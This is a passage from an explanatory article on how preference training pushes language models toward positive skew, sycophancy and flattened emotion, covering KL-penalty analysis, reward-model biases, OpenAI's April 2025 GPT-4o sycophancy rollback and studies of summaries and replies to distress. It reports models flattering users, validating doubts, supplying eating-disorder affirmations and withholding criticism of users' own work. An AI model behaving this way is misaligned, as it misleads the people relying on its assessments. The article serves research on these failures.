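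The assumption that the answers are otherwise equally good matters most. If the critical answer is more accurate and raters reward that accuracy with an extra 0.2, the critical answer scores 0.1 higher overall. With β at 0.05, critical answers would then rise from 40% to about 83%.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues consider a model that reproduces the raters' preferences. In the example, it would give kind answers 52.5% of the time and critical ones 47.5%, which is more criticism than the starting model gives. Standard RLHF produces such a model only when β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no useful language model does. In the example, critical answers fall slightly, to 38%, even with β at 1, because the starting model's tendency toward kind answers carries over.

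If the starting model criticises 1% of the time and raters have no preference either way, ideal training leaves the figure at 1%, whatever the value of β. When the starting model almost never gives one of two answers, ordinary differences in reward may not be enough to make that answer common. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the version trained on demonstrations seldom criticised, a developer could therefore fix every bias in the reward model and still have a chat model that seldom criticises.

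The team tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated how likely the starting model was to give one rather than the other. The result was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The problem is probably smaller for criticism than these figures suggest. The probability of an exact sentence falls quickly as it gets longer, and the team thinks differences in length may explain the extreme figures. A model might also be very unlikely to write one particular criticism and still criticise often, because it can word the same point in thousands of ways.

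Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. Used alone, this term made the smaller model's text unreadable, so they applied it only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. By their own measure, the revised method brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. They tested β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and did not measure valence. They also say that matching raters' preferences makes sense only where there is no single correct answer. The meal-delivery plan isn't such a case. If half the raters would rather not hear about the loss, it doesn't follow that a model should mention it half the time.

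*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing of a model's answers to reward maximisation itself and treats the KL penalty only as an opposing force. This can be reconciled with the work of Xiao and colleagues, who also show that without any penalty, a model trained on a 51% to 49% preference would always give the majority's answer. The penalty prevents that by pulling the model back towards its starting version. Strengthening it therefore reduces the exaggeration of raters' preferences but preserves more of any skew in the starting model.

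Real training could also narrow a model more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, and models that can't represent the ideal solution exactly. It predicts that when β is small, training tends towards a model that repeats one correct answer. The same might happen with kind answers to a request for feedback, though rewards for feedback are rarely all or nothing.

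Losses of this kind are hard to notice in ordinary use. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay on the writer Gwern's website, points out that a loss of diversity shows up only across many outputs. The founder of the meal business sees one polite and reasonable reply. To find out that the model criticised such plans 40% of the time before training and 8% of the time after, someone would have to collect many replies from both versions.

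### Hedging, vagueness and exclamation marks

Reward models do not seem to favour every kind of softening. Softened criticism often contains a hedge, like the "may" in "You may want to keep an eye on margins", and older evidence suggests that reward models score hedges low. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with phrases that models use to introduce an answer. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

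By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward scores between plain and hedged phrases implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The datasets used to train this reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and in direct comparisons hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts. The reward model may have amplified the preference in its training data, although hedging is also less useful in statements about a capital city than on most other subjects. Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3. When asked to express their certainty, the base version and the one trained on demonstrations hedged more often than they expressed confidence, while the RLHF version expressed confidence more often.

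A penalty on hedges could make a model's answers more negative or more positive. It would turn "the price may be too low" into a blunter criticism, but it would also turn "the business may succeed" into a promise. The net effect depends on whether the model hedges bad news more often than good news, which questions about capital cities can't show.

Vagueness also softens criticism, and reward models may score it higher than hedging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and chat models acting as judges on one feature of an answer at a time. When the feature was vagueness, the models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time, and the study counts vagueness among the superficial qualities that models overvalue. "Margins deserve some thought" contains no hedge, but it is vague enough to hide the loss. A reward model that penalised hedges and rewarded vagueness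 would discourage hedged criticism but encourage vague criticism.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can prefer. An exclamation mark makes an answer more upbeat but adds no favourable claim, so this preference might raise a sentiment score without removing any criticism.

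Researchers have begun to test for sentiment directly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests seven reward models with JudgeBiasBench, including two of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied in 2025. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), the tests for superficial qualities have separate parts for sentiment, sycophancy, assertiveness, length and three other qualities.

However, correcting a preference for upbeat answers may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct one bias in a reward model, training pressure shifts to others, and it lists overconfidence and agreement with the user among the known biases. A developer who removed only the preference for a cheerful tone might end up with a chat model that is less cheerful but just as reluctant to tell the founder that the price is too low.

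## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained the training and testing. The case matters here because one of the changes added a direct measure of users' approval to the rewards, in a product that 500 million people were using each week.

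When OpenAI trains a ChatGPT model by reinforcement learning, it combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

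OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding another signal can weaken the main signal's influence even if its scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer about the meal-delivery plan 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. The flattering answer then leads by 0.1 overall, and by the formula for ideal training, a lead that small can be enough to make honest answers rare.

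### Testing, release and withdrawal

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model. They said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

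The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore have looked like an improvement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

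OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example reported by Bloomberg. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Because the user had asked for these affirmations, the reply also shows a model following a harmful instruction. Such examples circulate because they are shocking, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often the new version behaved this way or how much worse it was than the old one.

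### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

The causal claims come from OpenAI, and outsiders have had no way to check them. The company called them an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish how it weighted the reward signals. Nor did it publish results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious test.

The two posts also differ slightly. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In the second, it blamed a combination of changes and said the update had added a reward based on those ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the incident, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was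 risky.

OpenAI had seen cases in which memory, the stored information about a user, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes a broad effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on messages containing claims that a good answer should often challenge or qualify. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The study didn't test the April version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that memory contributed to that failure.

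### Why approval favours agreement

Before the incident, researchers had looked for a preference for agreement in training data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred.

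The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in data it had not seen, almost as many as a large reward model trained on the same comparisons (about 72%). No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The crowdworkers mildly preferred agreement, but they also had several other preferences, including truthfulness, and some of these worked against agreement.

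Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either agreed with the user's misconception or corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. People also chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. However, the agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

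Preferences can't be the whole cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when Anthropic began training it with reinforcement learning, though some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. When Anthropic used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another of its models, two forms of sycophancy declined.

The data and models are old, and the newer Meta study weakens the simplest interpretation of the data. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three sets of human preferences and had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

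| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where agreement was appropriate, such as valid factual claims. The datasets differed most in cases where agreement was inappropriate. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

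Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between answers to their own questions, so it is the closest of the three datasets to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT. Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, were paid to compare answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. People may be more forgiving of flattery when it is directed at them. But the datasets also differ in subject matter and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

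Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are usually right in the training data, a model may learn that agreement earns reward, whether or not the user's claim is valid. Training could therefore teach a model to agree with false claims even if the developer removed every rating that rewarded false praise.

### Automated raters and flattery

Developers increasingly replace human raters with models, and some of these models favor flattering answers more often than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* includes a test with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. Each question came with two answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while chat models judging the same answers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the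 time.

The four reward models in the study did not share this excess. They favored flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on 40.6% of the pairs. Retraining them to score flattering answers lower raised the disagreement to 44.4%. The human raters were judging answers to someone else's opinion, so the study may understate how much people like being told they are right.

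Instructions to an automated rater can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a chat model as judge. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Telling the judge to emphasise these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement from the trained model than telling it to suppress them. The effect is modest, given that they chose the values to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

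### Whose plan is it?

Sycophancy, unlike a general positive skew, depends on whose work or opinion is at stake. Researchers can separate the two by showing a model the same text several times and changing only who the user says it belongs to. The table gives invented scores for the meal-delivery plan, assumed to deserve 4 out of 10, when the user calls it their own, a stranger's or a rival's.

| Model's bias | User's plan | Stranger's plan | Rival's plan |
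|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| General positive skew | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A researcher who asked only about the user's plan would see a 7 from both the generally positive model and the sycophantic one. Presenting the plan as a stranger's distinguishes the two models, and presenting it as a rival's checks whether the model also criticises work that the user would like to see fail. Three equal scores of 7 show a general skew only because the plan is known to deserve a 4, and they would be correct for a better plan. The swap can measure sycophancy without an outside standard, but measuring a general skew requires a text with a known fault.

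Sharma and colleagues ran an early version of the swap with poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They asked five assistants for feedback on each text, then repeated the request with an added sentence like "I wrote the poem" or "I did not write the poem". The assistants often gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it. They gave more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it, which a general preference for good news wouldn't produce.

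The grammar of a prompt can have a similar effect. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agree with a wrong opinion considerably more often when the prompt begins "I believe" than when it begins "They believe".

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, ran a larger swap on seven models. They used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked each model to comment on what "the narrator" had done, and also sent it the same posts as messages from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not criticise the user in 27.7% of the posts where it criticised the narrator, compared with 40.6% for GPT-5 and 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Few verdicts moved the other way. Llama criticised the user in 4.0% of the posts where it favoured the narrator, GPT-5 in 3.5% and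 Claude in none.

When the narrators were strangers, the models criticised most of them, from 58% for a small Qwen model to 94% for Claude. These models evidently make negative judgments when asked, which counts against a strong general skew on this kind of question. A milder skew is still possible, because nobody knows how many narrators were really in the wrong. Even with some verdicts withheld, Claude would have told about 68% of users that they were wrong.

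The gap probably overstates sycophancy, because the two conditions differed in more than ownership. Li and colleagues asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions in one condition, but in the other they sent the post as the user's own, without that instruction. A model that doesn't volunteer a verdict on the user's post may be answering a different request. They could fix this by asking the same question in both conditions.

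They also tested posts giving unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with a stranger's opinion rarely endorsed it fully when the user presented it as their own. More often, the models found some merit in it or took no position, so the sycophancy consisted mainly of softening and withholding disagreement.

Neither experiment included a rival. Syco-bench, a small benchmark, comes closer. One of its tests attributes an idea to the user or to someone else, and another asks the model to settle an argument between the user and a friend. Scores on its four tests are only weakly related across models, so a model that favours the user's ideas may not take the user's side in arguments. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of what its creators call social sycophancy, presents a moral conflict from each side in turn and finds that models tend to support whichever side the user takes. Sycophancy could explain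 that result, but so could leniency, because a model that was lenient with everybody would also tell both parties that they had done nothing wrong. Asking the model about the other party in each case would distinguish the two explanations, because a lenient model would excuse that person too.

OpenAI has not published a swap test of the withdrawn GPT-4o, but its description of the model suggests sycophancy. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, which a bias toward good news alone would not explain.

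### Rules on candour and recent measurements

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the update. In its February 2025 Model Spec, it told models to behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported at the time. In its summary of the document, OpenAI said that models should "give critical feedback when appropriate". The rule had little effect because no launch test measured whether the model followed it. After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

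Honesty is one of the main requirements in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest and to avoid deliberate vagueness. This guidance covers softened and evasive answers as well as false praise, so it also applies to general positive skew.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behavior. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, with 596 prompts testing 225 separate points, so the improvement may have little to do with flattery. The grader was also an OpenAI model, and the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

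More specific tests still find the problem in later models. GPT-5 withheld two-fifths of its critical verdicts in the Reddit experiment, although OpenAI had said it trained the model to be less sycophantic. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, from a 2026 conference, reports that GPT 5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of self-contradictory maths problems. In that paper, sycophancy means working on an impossible problem as if it made sense, which is very different from overpraising a business plan.

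*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that such differences in definition make the results hard to compare. *ELEPHANT* counts four behaviours as sycophantic, including indirectness, which means softening criticism or guidance. A model that softened its criticism of everyone's work would score as sycophantic on that measure, even if it treated the user's work no differently from anyone else's.

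## Softened content: summaries of emotional text and replies to distress

An average can hide softening completely. Suppose a model summarises five passages, and a classifier scores the sentiment of each passage and summary from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The table gives invented scores for the originals and for two possible sets of summaries.

| Passage | Original | Everything flattened | Only bad news softened |
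|---|---|---|---|
| A death in the family | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| A dispute with a landlord | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A change to a bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new job | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The birth of a child | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Mean** | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| **Variance** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely the scores spread. When the model flattens everything, the scores for the death and the birth both move halfway to neutral. The mean stays at 0 while the variance falls by three-quarters, so a researcher who reported only the mean would miss the change. Variance also falls when the model softens only the bad news, but the mean then rises to 0.12. Researchers therefore need both measures to tell a positive skew from general flattening.

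Flattening can still make a model look too positive. If the collection contained only the death, the landlord and the timetable, halving every score would raise the mean from −0.4 to −0.2. The same would happen with any collection of mostly complaints or incident reports. Meta's sentiment scores for Code Llama and the figures from the 2025 web study are averages, so they can't show whether strong positive and negative statements both became milder.

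### Summaries that turn neutral

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) looked for this flattening in summaries of Reddit posts and news articles that were clearly positive or negative. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on example summaries, then on preferences using either RLHF or DPO. They scored the sentiment of the summaries with classifiers and calculated the variance of the scores across each dataset. The last column of the table compares each result with that of the model trained only on examples.

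| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | – | 0.210 | – |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper puts the fall in variance at 30–40% for RLHF and 25–30% for DPO, roughly the average over the three settings of each. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so these percentages make the change look larger than it would to a reader. If every summary's score moved towards the mean by the same proportion, a 42% fall in variance would bring each score only about 24% closer to it.

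A small test with people had a similar result. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated the RLHF versions 2.1 for expressiveness on average, against 3.4 for the versions from the model trained only on examples. ROUGE-L, a standard quality measure that counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary, would not have revealed the problem, because it rose slightly as the variance fell.

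Krasitskii and colleagues do not report mean sentiment, so their results can't show whether bad news lost more strength than good news. They found that the distribution of sentiment in the summaries moved further from that of the source texts after RLHF, but their measure doesn't show whether the shift was positive or negative. The results are therefore evidence of softening, but only indirect evidence of a positive skew.

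Without the figures from before RLHF, we can't tell which language's sentiment it suppressed most. The paper states that the effect was strongest in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian, but in its own table English has the lowest variance after RLHF (0.121), compared with 0.175 for Hungarian and 0.187 for Arabic.

A companion paper from June, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), also gives the variance of the source texts. From source to summary, variance fell by 25% in English, from 0.72 to 0.54, and by 38% in Hungarian, from 0.64 to 0.40. The larger drop in Hungarian fits the claim about word forms, but the team had translated the datasets by machine, which can itself change how strong a text sounds. The comparison also mixes the effect of RLHF with that of shortening a text. The two papers define variance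 differently, across a dataset in one and within a text in the other, although some of the same figures appear in both.

### The case against the KL penalty

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the flattening on the KL penalty. Their evidence comes from a method they call policy attribution, which divides the training loss into three parts: the reward, the KL penalty, and clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. Each part can raise or lower a token's probability. For the 10% of tokens with the strongest sentiment, they estimated each part's effect at 50 points on a straight line between the parameters of the starting model and those of the trained model. They then added up the estimates to give each token a score for each part. A negative score means that the part made the token less likely.

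The table in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* shows that 82% of the KL penalty's attribution on emotional words is negative, compared with 58% of the reward's and 75% of clipping's. The paper wrongly claims that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of all negative attribution on these words. The companion paper estimates the KL penalty's share of the total suppression at 62%, with 28% for the reward and 10% for clipping.

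The companion also reports the penalty's average score by type of word: −0.34 for negative words, −0.31 for positive words and −0.12 for neutral words. If these figures are right, the penalty weakens positive and negative language almost equally.

The difficulty with blaming the penalty is that it contains no preference for neutral words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual estimate of the penalty for a single token:

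penalty ≈ β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

Here π is the token's probability in the model during training and π_ref is its probability in the starting model, so the penalty is zero wherever the two agree. Suppose the starting model gives the word "devastated" a 2% chance at some point in a summary, and β is 0.1. If training raises the chance to 4%, the penalty for using the word is about 0.07. If training lowers it to 1%, the penalty is about −0.07, a small bonus for using the word. The penalty therefore makes an emotional word less likely only after something else has made it more likely than it was in the starting model.

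A strong penalty could still keep summaries neutral if the starting model already wrote them that way. This is plausible, because summarising loses emotion even without preference training. *Multilingual sentiment analysis of summarized texts* (Krasitskii et al., 2026) tested T5 and BART, older summarisers that rewrite a text in new words. Classifiers identified sentiment less accurately from the summaries than from the full texts, by 3.6% in English and 8–12% in Finnish and Arabic.

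But the figures for RLHF count against this explanation too. The starting model has the highest variance in the table, at 0.210, so a stronger penalty should bring the trained model's variance back towards that figure. Instead, raising β from 0.05 to 0.20 lowered the variance from 0.184 to 0.073.

Such a pattern is possible in theory. Suppose the reward model scores neutral summaries fairly high and a rare, very emotional kind even higher. By the reward-tilting formula, a weak penalty would let the rare kind become common, while a stronger one would keep it rare and make neutral summaries dominant. Even then, the variance would have to rise again at some β above 0.20, and the team tested no values in that range.

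Experiments on other properties of text give mixed results. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used a different kind of training and found that stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) expected a stronger penalty to preserve variety on the same Reddit summarising task, but it reduced the variety of summaries for each post. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more variety under a stronger penalty. None of these experiments measured sentiment, but Kirk and colleagues' result shows that training can depart from what we would expect from the formula.

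Bland text can also appear without a KL penalty. *SuperHF* (2023) describes a model trained with the KL coefficient at zero, in which optimizing for reward produced evasive answers. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every hostile prompt and to some other harmless ones.

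The attribution scores don't resolve the matter. In the companion paper, the reward's average score is 0.42 for positive emotional words and 0.40 for negative ones. If the reward makes emotional words more common and the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, the trained model should write at least as emotionally as the starting model, but it wrote less emotionally. The formula for the scores is also incomplete. As the August paper prints it, the derivative for the KL penalty equals 1 for every token, emotional or neutral, so the team must have calculated something the formula doesn't describe.

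The classifiers and the annotators agree, which is reasonable evidence that RLHF flattened these summaries, although the human test was small. The evidence that the KL penalty caused the flattening is weak. An experiment with a constant reward would test the penalty directly. If every summary received the same reward, only the penalty would distinguish them, and the model should not change. If the summaries still became flatter, that would point to a fault in the training procedure.

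Kirk and colleagues used another control that isolates the reward model. Without any reinforcement learning or KL penalty, they had the model trained on examples write 16 summaries of each text and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If the chosen summaries were more neutral than the rejected ones, that would mean the reward model itself scores neutral summaries higher, and perhaps that the people whose choices trained it preferred them too.

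### A lighter penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues also propose fixing this by weakening the KL penalty for emotional words only. They identify those words with a word list or a classifier and multiply the penalty's weight, β, by 1 − γ. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.3, the weight for emotional words falls to 0.07.

This raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and to 0.167 with γ at 0.5. The team reports improvements of 18.2% and 21.7%, which are close to the gains as a share of the starting model's variance. The gains are 42% and 52% of the variance that RLHF had removed. The distribution of sentiment also moved back towards that of the source texts, which suggests that the model was recovering emotion from the originals and not simply adding strong words. The annotators rated the new summaries 2.9 for expressiveness, compared with 2.1 for ordinary RLHF and 3.4 for training on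 examples alone.

However, a weaker penalty on every word did about as well. Ordinary RLHF with β at 0.05 had a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L score of 36.2, while the special penalty with γ at 0.5 had a variance of 0.167 and a score of 36.3. A developer who wants livelier summaries could apparently just lower β. Justifying the more complicated method would require evidence that it preserves more emotion than a uniform penalty at the same quality.

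### Replies to people in distress

Models flatten emotion in replies and continuations as well as in summaries. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemma, Llama and Claude models reply to emotional Twitter posts or continue them, and found a general drift towards neutral text. In one set of results, only 13% of sad posts and 10% of joyful ones led to text with the same emotion. *DSIPA* (2026) uses sentiment to detect machine-written text. When a model rewrites emotional passages to be less emotional, human-written passages change a lot and machine-written ones change less, probably because they had less emotion to begin with.

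A summary of a sad post should convey its sadness, but a good reply to the post may be calm, practical or hopeful. Judging whether a reply is too hopeful requires comparing it with what the poster needed.

Almajed and ALdayel, in *Incongruent Positivity* (2026), attempted this with posts from four Reddit forums. They classed 379 posts about grief and stress as severe concerns and 366 requests for general or relationship advice as mild ones. For each post they took the highest-ranked human reply and generated another with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small chat model. Two trained annotators then looked for three kinds of misguided positivity:

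- A dismissive reply treats the person as overreacting, for example by telling someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking and move on.
- A minimising reply plays the problem down with generic advice. The example is a student with burnout who hears that everyone goes through this and should drink more water.
- An unrealistic reply makes an impractical promise, such as telling someone who has failed a test three times that self-belief will make everything work out.

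| Replies | Dismissive | Minimising | Unrealistic | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild concerns, human | 11.9% | 56.8% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Mild concerns, model | 3.5% | 19.4% | 1.1% | 76.1% |
| Severe concerns, human | 7.0% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 64.2% |
| Severe concerns, model | 15.4% | 33.0% | 0.5% | 51.0% |

These figures come from the paper's chart, where each row adds up to about 100%. The paper's text assigns some of them to the wrong groups. The model did far better than people on mild concerns and somewhat worse on severe ones. People were more careful when concerns were severe, but the model's share of misguided replies doubled, from 24% for mild concerns to 49% for severe ones.

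The annotators also chose which of the two replies gave more emotional relief, without knowing which one a person had written. For mild concerns, they preferred the model's reply in 65.8% of cases and the human one in 1.6%. For severe concerns, they preferred the human reply in 50.1% and the model's in 33.8%. This may be partly because people mentioned a similar experience of their own in about a third of their replies to severe concerns, while the model almost never did. A chatbot has never been bereaved, for example, so it could not honestly do the same.

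The comparison is less certain for severe concerns, where annotators agreed poorly on which replies showed misguided positivity (Cohen's kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for mild concerns) and the gap between people and the model was much smaller. Top-ranked Reddit comments are also an odd standard for mild concerns, since readers may vote for bluntness or wit. The model has only one billion parameters, so its replies are weak evidence of how the much larger assistants of 2026 would respond. Almajed and ALdayel did not test a base model, so their study can't show whether preference training affected the replies.

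The researchers trained two larger models on existing supportive replies, using either replies with a strong emotional reaction or replies with almost none. After training on the strong reactions, the models minimised people's concerns more often. The rate reached 62.1% for Mistral's replies to mild concerns and 53.4% for Llama's replies to severe ones. Training on the unemotional replies produced more answers without misguided positivity. This suggests that selecting for emotional warmth may also increase false reassurance. But the classifier that labelled the replies was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

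### When comfort loses information

Comfort is often the right response to distress. Someone whose mother has just died isn't asking for an assessment of their situation, so a reply that offers sympathy and says that grief usually becomes easier to bear leaves out nothing they need. Such a reply isn't biased just because it scores higher on sentiment than the post. The annotators seem to have accepted this kind of reassurance. The model often told people with mild concerns that their trouble would pass, and most of its replies to them still counted as free of misguided positivity.

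A comforting reply is misleading when it gives someone a wrong idea of how serious their situation is or leaves out something they need for a decision. The student who has failed a test three times may be deciding whether to pay for a fourth attempt. A reply that promises success hides the fact that trying again with the same study method would likely waste that money. An equally kind reply could say that the current method isn't working. By this standard, some replies that the annotators marked down, such as advice to stop overthinking and take a deep breath, are unkind but not misleading.

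Softening is harder to justify in a summary than in a reply, because the summary's reader may never see the original. If a volunteer writes to a charity that she is exhausted and can't go on, and a model summarizes her message as "concerns about workload", the manager learns the subject of the message but not its urgency. Researchers could measure this loss without a sentiment classifier by showing the original messages to one group of managers and the summaries to another, then asking both groups how soon they would reply.

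## Forecasts of how conversations end, checked against what happened

Hopeful forecasts can be compared with what happened, whereas it is hard to say how hopeful a reply to a grieving person should be. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, had language models read the first part of a conversation between people and estimate the chance that it would end in a particular way. The researchers knew how every conversation had ended, so they could tell justified optimism from bias. They used eight collections of conversations, and in four of them the ending being forecast was an emotionally bad one.

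| Conversation | Outcome the model forecast | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors discussing an article | Personal attack | Personal attack |
| Reddit users defending opinions | Personal attack | Personal attack |
| Two people dividing camping supplies | Both are happy | Someone is unhappy |
| One person asking another to give to charity | Donation | Refusal |
| Buyer and seller on Craigslist | Best deal for the buyer | – |
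| Two people dividing a set of items | Deal | – |
| Wikipedia editors debating a deletion | Article deleted | – |
| Lawyers and judges in court | Petitioner wins | – |

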